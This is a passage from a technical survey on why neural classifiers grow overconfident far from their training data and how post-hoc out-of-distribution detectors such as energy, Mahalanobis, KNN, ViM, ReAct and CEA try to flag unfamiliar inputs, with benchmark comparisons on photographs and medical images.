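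The proof requires that no two rows of V are identical. Two classes can then tie for the largest v_k·x only along exceptional directions, which is why the theorem holds for "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine normal training producing identical rows, unless the network's output is constant. They know of no way to train a network so that the condition fails in every polytope that extends to infinity.

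Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the gap by a fixed T doesn't stop it growing without limit. In the example, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability at x = 10 from 0.9997 to 0.98, but the probability reaches 0.9997 again by x = 18. A rule that refers low-confidence cases to a person also misses these cases, because their confidence is high. Since the last layer's weights are fixed, the gap can grow without limit only if some activation in the penultimate layer does too. The capturing extreme activations method uses this fact.

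### A classifier whose confidence fades with distance

Not every classifier behaves this way. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares an input with stored training examples and computes the logit of class k as

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

Here x_l is a training example, α_kl is a learned weight, and γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every exponential is close to 0, so every logit is too, and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K.

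Hein and colleagues also prove how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every probability is within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.5. Any input further than that from every training example gets a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 for each class.

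The comparison shows that rising confidence results from the ReLU design and is not necessary for classification. But Hein and colleagues did not offer RBF networks as a replacement. They left finding neural networks with a similar guarantee as an open problem.

### How far is far?

The ReLU theorem does not specify how far an input must be from the training data before confidence rises, so the rise might begin only at extremely large inputs. Hein and colleagues generated images of random noise, multiplied all the pixel values by a common factor, and looked for the smallest factor at which confidence reached 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Confidence reached 99.9% in every trial, as the theorem predicts. Training the networks to give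 low confidence on noise images raised the median factor for MNIST to 3 × 10¹⁵ but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

These distances vary a lot, and ordinary errors can exceed the smallest, a factor of 1.5. For example, entering a weight in pounds as kilograms inflates it by a factor of about 2.2. However, models trained on patient records may differ from image networks in how sensitive they are to such errors.

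Work on networks that predict a quantity also suggests that the straight-line behaviour starts close to the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case, starting almost at the edge of the data. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, the researchers also proved that the slope approaches its final value with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. This result is stronger than the polytope argument, which guarantees only that the bends stop at some distance. But the proof and experiments used squared error, and classifiers usually train on log loss, so the findings may not carry over to classifiers.

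### Changing one variable

A typing mistake or a change of units usually affects one variable rather than multiplying the whole record by the same factor. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) adapted the argument to errors in a single variable, partly to explain why they and a colleague had found uncertainty estimates so unreliable on patient records.

If one variable grows while the others stay fixed, the input again moves along a straight line and eventually stays in a single polytope. From then on, the gap between any two logits is a linear function of that variable, so it either grows without limit in one direction or stays constant. In both cases, the softmax probabilities converge to fixed values.

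Confidence that approaches a fixed value need not approach 1. Suppose that in the last polytope the two logits are 2u + w and 2u − w, and an error multiplies u. Both logits change by the same amount, so their gap stays at 2w. With w = 0.5, the confidence is 0.73 however large u becomes. To prove that the confidence tends to 1, Ulmer and Cinà also assume that the variable's column in V contains no duplicates, so that each logit responds to the variable at a different rate. This example doesn't meet that assumption, because the column for u contains 2 twice.

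Their main theorem has three conditions:

- V has no zero entries in the last polytope, so every logit responds to every variable there.
- Only one variable changes at a time.
- The variable is a real number that can grow without limit.

A zero entry in V can arise when a decision boundary, where two classes have equal logits, runs parallel to an axis. In one two-dimensional example, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero in V, all of them in a single polytope. The variable must also start from a nonzero value, since multiplying zero changes nothing. In standardised data, zero is the average reading, so scaling has no effect on a variable that starts at its average.

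The convexity argument extends beyond one variable because it works along any straight line, except one that follows a decision boundary. In the example, confidence stays at 0.5 for every input with w = 0, however large u becomes.

Ulmer and Cinà also state a stronger result, that the prediction stops responding to small changes in any variable. The example satisfies all their conditions, but increasing w from 0.5 to 1 still raises the confidence from 0.73 to 0.88. The stronger result requires the gaps between logits to grow, not just the logits themselves.

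### Averaging several networks

One might hope that several networks would disagree far from the data and so reveal that the input is unfamiliar. Ulmer and Cinà consider ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units in one network and repeats the prediction. Each network in the group has its own polytopes, but each ends up in a last one, so any score computed from their predictions settles too. They prove this for four measures:

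- the highest softmax probability, after averaging the predictions if there are several
- the variance of each class's probability across the networks, averaged over the classes
- the entropy of the averaged prediction
- mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty introduced earlier

What matters is where the scores settle. Imagine four networks and two classes, and suppose each network becomes certain of one class as the variable grows. The scores then depend only on how the networks split:

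| Split between classes | Highest averaged probability | Class variance | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If all four agree, the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network. If they split evenly, all the scores reach their maximum uncertainty and a threshold would flag the input. The scores don't distinguish a value ten times too large from one a million times too large in either case.

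Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such models cannot reliably detect OOD inputs when the conditions hold. That is fair if "reliably" means that uncertainty must keep rising with distance. But a detector only needs to score unfamiliar inputs higher than familiar ones, so a score that levels off at a high level would be enough. The theorem does not determine that level, and Ulmer and Cinà say that its relation to the diversity of the networks remains to be explored.

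Their plots of a small synthetic dataset, two interlocking half-moons of points, fit this interpretation. A single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble all produced large open areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent for an "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ.

### Inputs that cannot grow without limit

The theorems describe what happens as inputs go to infinity, but many inputs are bounded. A pixel, for example, has a minimum and maximum brightness, usually scaled to 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues state that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason.

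Even so, nonsense images with pixel values within the limits can easily get high confidence. After the brightened noise images from the scaling test were clipped to the range from 0 to 1, between 98.7% and 99.9% of them, depending on the dataset, still got a confidence above 95%. Most of these images were no longer ordinary noise. At the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10, about 88% of the pixel values would exceed 1 and be clipped to maximum brightness.

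Milder noise gave a different result. Hein and colleagues blurred noise images, stretched their contrast to fill the permitted range, and measured the average confidence. They then searched near each image for the version with the highest confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3:

| Training data | Test images | Blurred noise | Noise after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
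| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

Average confidence was lower on blurred noise than on familiar images in all four cases, and also lower on every set of unfamiliar photographs or drawings tested. So although the network assigns very high confidence to many meaningless images within the limits, and an attacker could find them quickly, an unfamiliar image that nobody has tampered with usually isn't one of them.

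Patient records fall in between because only some of their variables can grow without limit. A laboratory value has no fixed maximum in a database, and a misplaced decimal point can multiply it by 1,000. The AUROC of 13.2 reported earlier for altered eICU records is what one would expect from the theory when a network grows more confident as such a value becomes more extreme. Clipping readings to a clinical range only stops them from growing without limit. Discrete variables such as sex or type of admission can't grow, and Ulmer and Cinà leave them to future work.

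### Smooth units, normalisation and attention

Many newer networks don't consist of affine pieces. Transformers, for example, commonly use Gaussian error linear units (GELUs), which multiply their input t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This gives a smooth curve that approaches 0 for very negative t and approaches t for large positive t. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELUs.

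The theorem of Hein and colleagues also holds for fully connected networks that use GELU instead of ReLU. For the same input, the outputs of the two functions never differ by more than about 0.17, and each later layer can magnify this difference only by a fixed factor. Replacing every GELU with a ReLU while keeping the same weights therefore changes the logits by a limited amount, however large the network's input. If the gaps between logits grow without limit in the ReLU network, they also do so in the GELU network. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves the related result that GELU and the similar Swish unit behave like ReLU at large scales.

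Experiments in *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) support this. The researchers trained 15 GELU networks to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but 14 of the networks contained units facing each way, so their outputs grew without limit in both directions. In the remaining network all the units faced the same way, so its output levelled off on the left. A network of sigmoid units, which are bounded on both sides, levelled off in both directions. These networks predicted a number from a single input, so the experiment measured the growth of raw outputs, not confidence.

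Layer normalisation has a larger effect. It subtracts the mean of a layer's activations for the current input and divides by their standard deviation. Activations of 1, 2 and 6 give the same result as 100, 200 and 600, so most of the effect of scaling disappears. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that confidence can tend to 1 only if the gap between the winning logit and every other logit grows without limit. Layer normalisation keeps the later layers bounded, including the logits, so the gap cannot grow this way.

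The guarantee still allows high confidence, because a bounded gap between logits can be large. A gap of 10 between two logits already gives a confidence of 0.99995. The guarantee also requires every path through the network to pass through the normalisation, since a skip connection around it could carry the growth to the logits. Rashid and colleagues note that batch normalisation gives no such guarantee. At test time it normally uses averages stored during training, so an extreme input stays extreme.

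Ziomek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying how infinitely wide networks train with squared error. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. With one layer-normalisation layer anywhere in a fully connected network, the prediction, averaged over random starting weights, stays below a bound for every input. The bound increases with the size of the training set and may be very loose. They also show that the result depends on training as well as layer normalisation, because networks with such a layer can fit the data equally well and still produce arbitrarily large outputs.

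Ziomek and colleagues saw the effect in ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, which they trained to predict a structural property of small proteins and tested on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the networks explained 50% of the variation with layer normalisation and 31% without it, while on small proteins the results were nearly equal. The researchers don't claim that bounded predictions are always better, since a real trend may continue beyond the training data.

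Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines parts of its input, also breaks the affine description, because it computes weights from the input and multiplies other functions of the input by them, and such a product is not affine. The bound of Ziomek and colleagues extends to very wide networks with attention if they begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation, but it applies to the size of the output and not to confidence.

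*Unmasking the Chameleons* includes a small direct test that plots the confidence of three kinds of network on two-dimensional data. For a plain fully connected network and a ResNet, confidence rose with distance from the data. FT-Transformer, a transformer designed for tables, only partly avoided the problem, as its confidence rose in some directions and fell in others.

### When predictions drift back to the average

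The strongest evidence that classifiers do not always grow more confident far from their training data comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They studied networks with high-dimensional inputs, mostly image classifiers but also a language model that rated product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training data. Across eight datasets, predictions moved closer to a constant as the inputs became more unfamiliar. This constant was usually near the best prediction possible without looking at the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data.

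Kang and colleagues trace this to the activations. Familiar inputs produce activations that line up with the directions in which the next layer's weights respond strongly. Activations from unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The logits are Wh + b, so they approach the offsets b as Wh shrinks. In the networks they examined, the accumulated offsets gave predicted probabilities close to each class's share of the training data.

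This doesn't contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because the two results concern different changes to the input. Kang and colleagues mainly rotated images, added noise or changed the style, and their theory assumes inputs of limited size. When an input is badly aligned, the logit gap grows slowly with α, but unless the slope is exactly zero, confidence still approaches 1 as α increases. How confidence changes therefore depends on whether an input is unfamiliar because of its pattern or because of its size. Even for unfamiliar patterns, the drift is only a tendency, and Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

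A prediction that drifts back to the average is also less reassuring when one class is common. With ten equally frequent classes, the average prediction has a confidence of 0.1, which a threshold would easily catch. In the eICU data, where few patients died, the average prediction is survival with a confidence of 0.93. A network that extracts nothing useful from an unfamiliar patient's record could still output that confidence. Rocha and colleagues consider this failure more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than an output that grows obviously extreme.

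## How detectors use a trained classifier to flag unfamiliar inputs

Because confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs, many detectors compute a different number from the same network. Post-hoc detectors do this without retraining, using the logits, the penultimate activations or both. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, give the common form. The detector computes a novelty score S(x) and flags the input x as OOD when

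S(x) ≥ λ

As with FPR95, an operator usually sets the threshold λ so that 95% of held-out ID inputs score below it, which requires only familiar data. The proportion of unfamiliar inputs the detector then catches depends on S. Many papers define S with the opposite sign, so that a higher score means a more familiar input.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest detectors use only the network's outputs. With logits z_k and softmax probabilities p_k, three common scores are:

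- Maximum softmax probability: S = 1 − max_k p_k, which is one minus the confidence
- Maximum logit: S = −max_k z_k
- Energy: S = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Training raises the logit of the correct class, so a familiar input usually has at least one large logit. An input with none of the features the network has learned should have only small logits.

The softmax discards part of this evidence because it depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of (10, 8, 8) and (3, 1, 1) both give a confidence of 0.79, but their largest logits are 10 and 3. This matters more when there are many classes. If a network gives a photograph of a dog a logit of 12 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for the other 998 classes, the confidence is only 0.50, although the network has strong evidence of a dog. A detector that uses the maximum logit correctly treats the photograph as familiar. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier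 (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that the two scores often perform alike on CIFAR-10, while the maximum logit can do much better on ImageNet.

The energy score uses all the logits but is usually close to the maximum logit. With K classes, the two differ by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes.

### Scores from the penultimate activations

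Other detectors measure how far an input's penultimate activations h lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis score uses the mean activations μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how the activations vary together around those means:

S = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. If the activations are uncorrelated, S is the sum of their squared deviations from the nearest class mean, with each deviation measured in standard deviations. The detector therefore accepts an input if its activations fall inside one of a set of ellipsoids of the same shape, each centered on a class mean.

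Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, point out that real activations may not have this shape. Suppose a class contains close-ups and distant views whose activations form two separate clusters. The class mean then lies in the gap between them, and an unfamiliar input whose activations fall there would get a very low novelty score.

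The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) score makes no assumption about shape. It stores the activations of training examples and measures the distance from a new input to its kth nearest neighbour among them:

S = ‖h − h_(k)‖

The detector has to store these examples and search through them each time it receives a new input. Implementations often first rescale each list of activations to length 1, which improves detection on images but discards the overall size of the activations.

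### One input, several scores

A made-up network with two classes and four penultimate-layer activations shows how these scores can disagree. Class A's logit is the sum of the first two activations, and class B's is the sum of the last two. Familiar inputs have mean activations of (4, 4, 1, 1) for class A and (1, 1, 4, 4) for class B, and each activation varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5.

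The table compares a typical class A input with two unfamiliar ones. The Mahalanobis column gives the square root of the score, and the last column gives the distance between the input and the class A mean after rescaling both to length 1.

| Activations | Logits | Confidence | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance | Rescaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 1, 1) | 8, 2 | 0.998 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
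| (40, 0, 1, 1) | 40, 2 | 1.000 | −40 | 72 | 0.78 |
| (40, 40, 10, 10) | 80, 20 | 1.000 | −80 | 105 | 0 |

Both unfamiliar inputs look more familiar than the typical one on all three output scores, because a larger logit counts as stronger evidence of familiarity. The Mahalanobis distance grows when an activation is far above or far below its usual values in the training data. About 95% of familiar inputs lie within 3.1 of their class mean, so a threshold of 3.1 flags both unfamiliar inputs by a wide margin.

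The last input's activations are exactly ten times those of a typical class A input, so the two sets of activations are identical after rescaling. A KNN detector that uses rescaled activations would therefore accept the input. This may be harmless for photographs, but it is a risk where one misplaced decimal point can make an input far too large.

### Combining logits and activations

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines both kinds of evidence. It works in four steps:

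1. Find the directions in which the training activations vary most.
2. Remove the part of h that lies along those directions. The remainder is the residual r.
3. Multiply the length of r by a constant α, chosen so that the result has the same average on the training data as the largest logit. This is the logit of a "virtual" class for unfamiliar inputs.
4. Compare the virtual logit with the real ones:

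S = α‖r‖ − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

In the made-up network, the classes differ in the sum of the first two activations and the sum of the last two, so these sums account for most of the variation. The residual consists of the differences within each pair. Its average length is 0.63 on familiar inputs, but its length is 28 on the unfamiliar input (40, 0, 1, 1). That input's virtual logit is therefore about 361, while its largest real logit is 40, so ViM flags it. ViM misses (40, 40, 10, 10), which has no residual and scores −80, below the average of about 0 for familiar inputs. ViM therefore detects unusual combinations of activations but can miss activations that are much too large if they occur in a familiar combination.

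### Capping the activations

Another approach still uses an output score but changes the activations before computing it. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) compared activations in the penultimate layer of an ImageNet network on familiar and unfamiliar images. The average activation was nearly the same for every unit on familiar images but varied much more across units on unfamiliar ones. A few units had unusually large averages on the unfamiliar images, which can produce large logits and high confidence.

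ReAct replaces every activation above a cap c with c:

h̄ = min(h, c)

It then computes the logits as Wh̄ + b and applies a standard detection score, usually energy. Sun and colleagues set c at the 90th percentile of activations on familiar data, so the cap lowers only the highest 10% of those activations.

In the made-up network, a cap of 5 changes (40, 0, 1, 1) to (5, 0, 1, 1). The energy score rises from −40 to −5.0, while typical class A inputs stay at −8. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs is about −6.8, so the detector now flags the unfamiliar input. It still fails to flag (40, 40, 10, 10), which the cap changes to (5, 5, 5, 5), with an energy score of −10.7.

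On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues lowered the average FPR95 from 58.41 to 31.43 over four unfamiliar datasets of plants and animals, scenes and textures. The improvement depends on the cap:

| Percentile used for the cap | FPR95 | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 58.41 | 75.08 |
| 99th | 44.57 | 75.12 |
| 90th | 31.43 | 73.75 |
| 80th | 41.51 | 71.93 |
| 65th | 74.62 | 67.14 |

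A cap that is too low also removes information about familiar images. The system can avoid the small loss of accuracy at the 90th percentile by using the original activations to classify any image the detector accepts. Capping helped much less on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 fell only from 35.60 to 32.91.

Sun and colleagues also show mathematically that capping lowers the average activation more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones if the unfamiliar inputs produce activations that are more spread out and skewed towards high values. They observed this skew on all four unfamiliar datasets but did not explain its cause. The skew is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar patterns produce a weaker signal, provided that a few activations are unusually high while most are unusually low.

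### Is capping the best reshaping?

Xu, Lian and colleagues, in *VRA* (2023), asked which change to the activations would work best. They looked for a function g that widens the gap between average familiar and unfamiliar activations while changing familiar activations as little as possible. For an activation z, it minimises

E_in[(g(z) − z)²] − 2λ(E_in[g(z)] − E_out[g(z)])

Here E_in and E_out are averages over familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and λ is now the weight given to widening the gap. If p_in(z) and p_out(z) are the densities of the value z in the two groups, setting the derivative to zero at each z gives

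g*(z) = z + λ(1 − p_out(z) / p_in(z))

An activation value that is four times as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones should fall by 3λ, and one that never occurs among unfamiliar inputs should rise by λ. On ImageNet, the formula lowers very low and very high activations and raises those in between, whereas capping only lowers the very high ones.

VRA approximates this by setting low activations to zero and capping high ones. A version called VRA+ also adds a constant to the middle range. On the same network and datasets as ReAct, FPR95 fell from 31.43 to 25.49 with VRA and to 23.31 with VRA+. The formula itself reached 3.50 when the researchers estimated the two densities from all the familiar and unfamiliar test data. No deployed system can be expected to match this best case, because p_out depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. For example, the best reshaping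 for photographs of plants may be wrong for photographs of textures.

Other methods reshape activations more drastically. ASH removes a large share of the activations in a late layer, and SCALE builds on ASH but scales the activations differently. Published figures for ASH differ widely. *VRA* reports an FPR95 of 50.32 for it on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, while *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports 22.80 on the same four datasets. ASH has several variants, which may explain the difference, but comparing results across papers still requires care.

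### Reading activation statistics

*DAVIS* uses information from just before the penultimate layer. In many image networks, each channel of the last convolutional layer produces a small grid of activations, with one activation for each part of the image. The network averages each grid to get one penultimate activation. Grids of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both average 1, although the first shows a weak response everywhere and the second shows a strong response in one place.

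DAVIS replaces the average of the grid with either the grid's maximum or the average plus a multiple of the grid's standard deviation. It then passes the result through the original final layer and computes the energy score. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using the maximum lowered FPR95 from 58.41 to 43.44. Adding DAVIS to ASH lowered FPR95 only from 22.80 to 22.32.

The difference was much larger on EfficientNet-b0, a network that uses smooth SiLU units instead of ReLUs. ASH had an FPR95 of 98.84 on this network, worse than plain energy's 81.49, while the standard-deviation version of DAVIS had 48.40. Hassan and colleagues attribute ASH's failure to SiLU, which leaves far fewer activations at or near zero. When they replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-18 with SiLU units, the reshaping methods again did little or no better than plain energy.

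Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, in *Catalyst* (2026), use similar statistics to rescale an existing score. For each channel i they take a statistic f_i, which is the mean, standard deviation or maximum of its grid. They cap it at c, add up the results and multiply:

γ(x) = Σ_i min(f_i(x), c)

S_new(x) = γ(x) · S(x)

For a negative score such as energy, a larger γ makes the input look more familiar. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, combining Catalyst with ReAct lowered FPR95 from 30.77 to 17.02. Catalyst also lowered the FPR95 of KNN from 64.05 to 31.11.

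The best ImageNet result used the channel mean, which is the ordinary penultimate activation, so the improvement must come from using the capped total and not from recovering information lost in averaging. On CIFAR-100 the lost information did matter, since the combined method had a lower FPR95 with the maximum (34.66) than with the mean (41.93). Catalyst barely improved on SCALE when the familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100, which has similar content.

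Both methods treat strong activations as a sign of familiarity, apart from the extremes that Catalyst caps. Yahiaoui and colleagues instead count how many activation statistics fall outside the range seen in training. They divide each class into clusters and record the minimum and maximum of every statistic in each cluster. A new input's score is the lowest count among the clusters of its predicted class. Their best-performing versions average such scores over the classes, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Capturing extreme activations, covered in the next section, also treats activations beyond a learned limit as a sign of unfamiliarity, but adds this evidence to an existing novelty score.

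### Comparisons on photographs

OpenOOD v1.5 tests detectors on "near" unfamiliar images, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and show other everyday objects. The far images include digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed images that overlapped with the training classes and tuned detectors on unfamiliar classes that do not appear in the test.

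For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are too varied for such a division, they grouped the unfamiliar datasets by how difficult they were for detectors. Lower scores on the near group therefore partly result from how they defined it. The standard test counts only semantic shift as OOD. A "full-spectrum" version adds blurred or otherwise altered images of known classes, which the detector should accept, and all current approaches perform much worse on it.

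Yahiaoui and colleagues report the following AUROC values under this protocol. ViT-B/16 is a Vision Transformer, and the last row is one of the averaged versions of their method.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, far | ImageNet, ResNet-50, far | ImageNet, ResNet-50, near | ImageNet, ViT-B/16, far | ImageNet, ViT-B/16, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.73 | 85.23 | 76.02 | 86.04 | 73.52 |
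| Mahalanobis | 89.72 | 74.25 | 55.44 | 92.60 | 79.04 |
| KNN | 92.96 | 90.18 | 71.10 | 90.81 | 74.11 |
| ViM | 93.48 | 92.68 | 72.08 | 92.84 | 77.03 |
| ASH | 78.49 | 95.74 | 78.17 | 51.56 | 53.21 |
| SCALE | 86.39 | 96.53 | 81.36 | not available | not available |
| Bounding boxes | 94.50 | 95.11 | 78.60 | 92.02 | 82.33 |

Changing the network reverses the ranking of detectors. ASH was among the best on the ResNet-50 but close to guessing on the transformer, while Mahalanobis rose from 74.25 on the ResNet-50 to 92.60 on the transformer for the same far images. The ranking also depends on how similar the unfamiliar images are to the training data. On the ResNet-50, ViM beat softmax confidence on far images but lost to it on near ones.

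Even the best detectors make many errors on near images. SCALE had the highest AUROC on these images for the ResNet-50, but its FPR95 was 59.76%, so it would accept about six in ten of the unfamiliar images.

*Catalyst* is not in this table because Hassan and colleagues chose not to use OpenOOD. They object that it leaves out several difficult datasets and lets developers tune detectors on unfamiliar images. They instead tune on familiar images with added noise, which is closer to the situation of a developer who does not know what inputs will arrive. But this also means their FPR95 of 17.02 cannot be compared with OpenOOD results.

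### Comparisons on medical images

The detectors that do best on photographs often do badly on medical images. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 datasets. They trained three classifiers, one to recognise dividing cells on tissue slides, one to identify instruments in gallbladder surgery and one to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing in brain scans. The near unfamiliar images included other cancers, other surgical instruments and brains with strokes or tumours. The AUROC values for these images were:

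| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 |
| KNN | 61.63 | 55.44 | 97.66 | 71.58 |
| ReAct with energy | 57.40 | 48.38 | 70.23 | 58.67 |
| Softmax confidence | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 |
| Energy | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 | 48.81 |
| Maximum logit | 56.58 | 40.17 | 49.47 | 48.74 |

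Softmax confidence, energy and the maximum logit performed about as well as guessing on average. Temperature scaling did not help, averaging 52.76. Detectors that used the penultimate activations did much better, but even they performed poorly on the tissue slides.

The surgery network shows why output scores can fail. Its mean confidence when predicting "grasper" was 79% on familiar images, but 94% on images of robotic instruments from another kind of operation. The activations for these instruments mostly lay near those for graspers, and "grasper" seems to have been the network's default label for tools it couldn't identify. Li and colleagues argue that this kind of failure is built into detectors that use a trained classifier. A later section examines their argument.

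A version of the Mahalanobis detector that combines distances from many layers scored far higher than any other method, with an average of 96.14. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this score may be misleading. The method learns how to weight the layers from validation data that include unfamiliar examples. It identified unfamiliar tissue almost perfectly when the cancer, species, scanner and hospital all differed from the training data, but did much worse when only the type of cancer differed. It may therefore be detecting the scanner more than the disease. That would help if a new scanner makes the classifier unreliable, but not if an unfamiliar disease appears in images from a familiar scanner.

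In OpenMIBOOD, unlike OpenOOD, detectors must also flag some changes that leave the correct label the same, such as surgical smoke or a different scanner. KNN had an AUROC of 34.05 on the smoky images, so it usually rated them as more familiar than clear ones. Images from unrelated procedures were not always easier to detect than images from related ones. In the surgery benchmark, ViM scored 81.14 on other abdominal operations but 55.34 on bowel polyps and eye surgery.

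Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that activation-based detectors suit medical images because these images vary less than photographs and usually fall into fewer classes, but have not tested this explanation. Their benchmark contains only images, so its ranking of detectors may not hold for tables of patient readings.

### Matching the detector to the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detector will suit a given network. They tested 22 scores on CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, using VGG-13, a convolutional network, and a fine-tuned Vision Transformer. They grouped unfamiliar datasets as near, mid or far by their distance from the training data, measured with CLIP, a separate image-and-text model.

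Their main metric, AUGRC, measures the share of all cases that a system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible threshold. They repeated the training five times for each setting and looked for groups of detectors whose results were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The leading groups were:

| Task | VGG-13 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Scores based on probabilities | Scores based on probabilities |
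| Near unfamiliar images | Mainly energy and maximum logit | No single family |
| Mid and far unfamiliar images | Mainly scores based on class means or decision boundaries | Mainly scores based on residuals or reconstruction error |

Softmax confidence remains a good way to find mistakes on familiar images, even where it is poor at finding unfamiliar ones. A system that must catch both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs may therefore need two scores.

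Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to neural collapse, in which the activations of each class gather tightly around their mean and the class means line up with the weights of the final layer. VGG-13 showed much stronger collapse than the transformer. Tight clusters make the distance to a class mean more informative, which fits the good results of distance-based scores on VGG-13. However, the evidence is correlational because they did not vary the degree of collapse directly.

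Rescaling the activations can also make a poor detector competitive. On ImageNet, a Mahalanobis detector with rescaled activations was the best detector in 34% of comparisons, against 6% without rescaling. The best detector depends on how the network was trained. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a test of 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s trained in different ways, in which none of 21 detectors was best for every training recipe.

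They then built a tool that uses eight measurements of neural collapse to recommend a shortlist of detectors for a new network, without needing any unfamiliar data for that network. They fitted it to VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks, where it recommended about eight of the 22 detectors. The gap between the best detector on each shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than if they had always used the strongest single detector. Part of this advantage comes from having about eight detectors to choose from instead of one, but random shortlists of the same length did worse than the recommended ones. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, however, random shortlists did about as well. Developers of such networks still need examples of unfamiliar inputs to choose a detector, and their choice may be wrong if the network later receives different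 kinds of unfamiliar inputs.

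## The capturing extreme activations method, step by step

Detectors that rely on the logits can rate an input as very familiar because its activations are far too large. Distance-based detectors are an alternative, but which detector works best varies from network to network. Azizmalayeri and colleagues instead keep the existing detector and add a second term to its score. They presented this method, capturing extreme activations (CEA), at the 2024 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

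Let f(x) be the novelty score from the existing detector. CEA flags the input x as OOD when

f(x) + λ · g(x) ≥ β

Here g(x) measures how extreme the penultimate activations are, λ is the weight of that measure, and β is the threshold for flagging. (The letters g, λ and γ stood for other things in earlier sections.) Azizmalayeri and colleagues want g to be no larger for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, so that adding it doesn't make detection worse. They also want it to rise with overconfidence, for example when an error multiplies a blood test result by 10, then 100, then 1,000. g isn't enough on its own, because many unfamiliar inputs produce no extreme activations and can only be detected with f.

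Their choice of g is

g(x) = ‖max(h − τ, 0)‖₂

where h is the list of penultimate activations and τ is a cutoff that few familiar activations exceed. The bars with a subscript 2 denote the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares.

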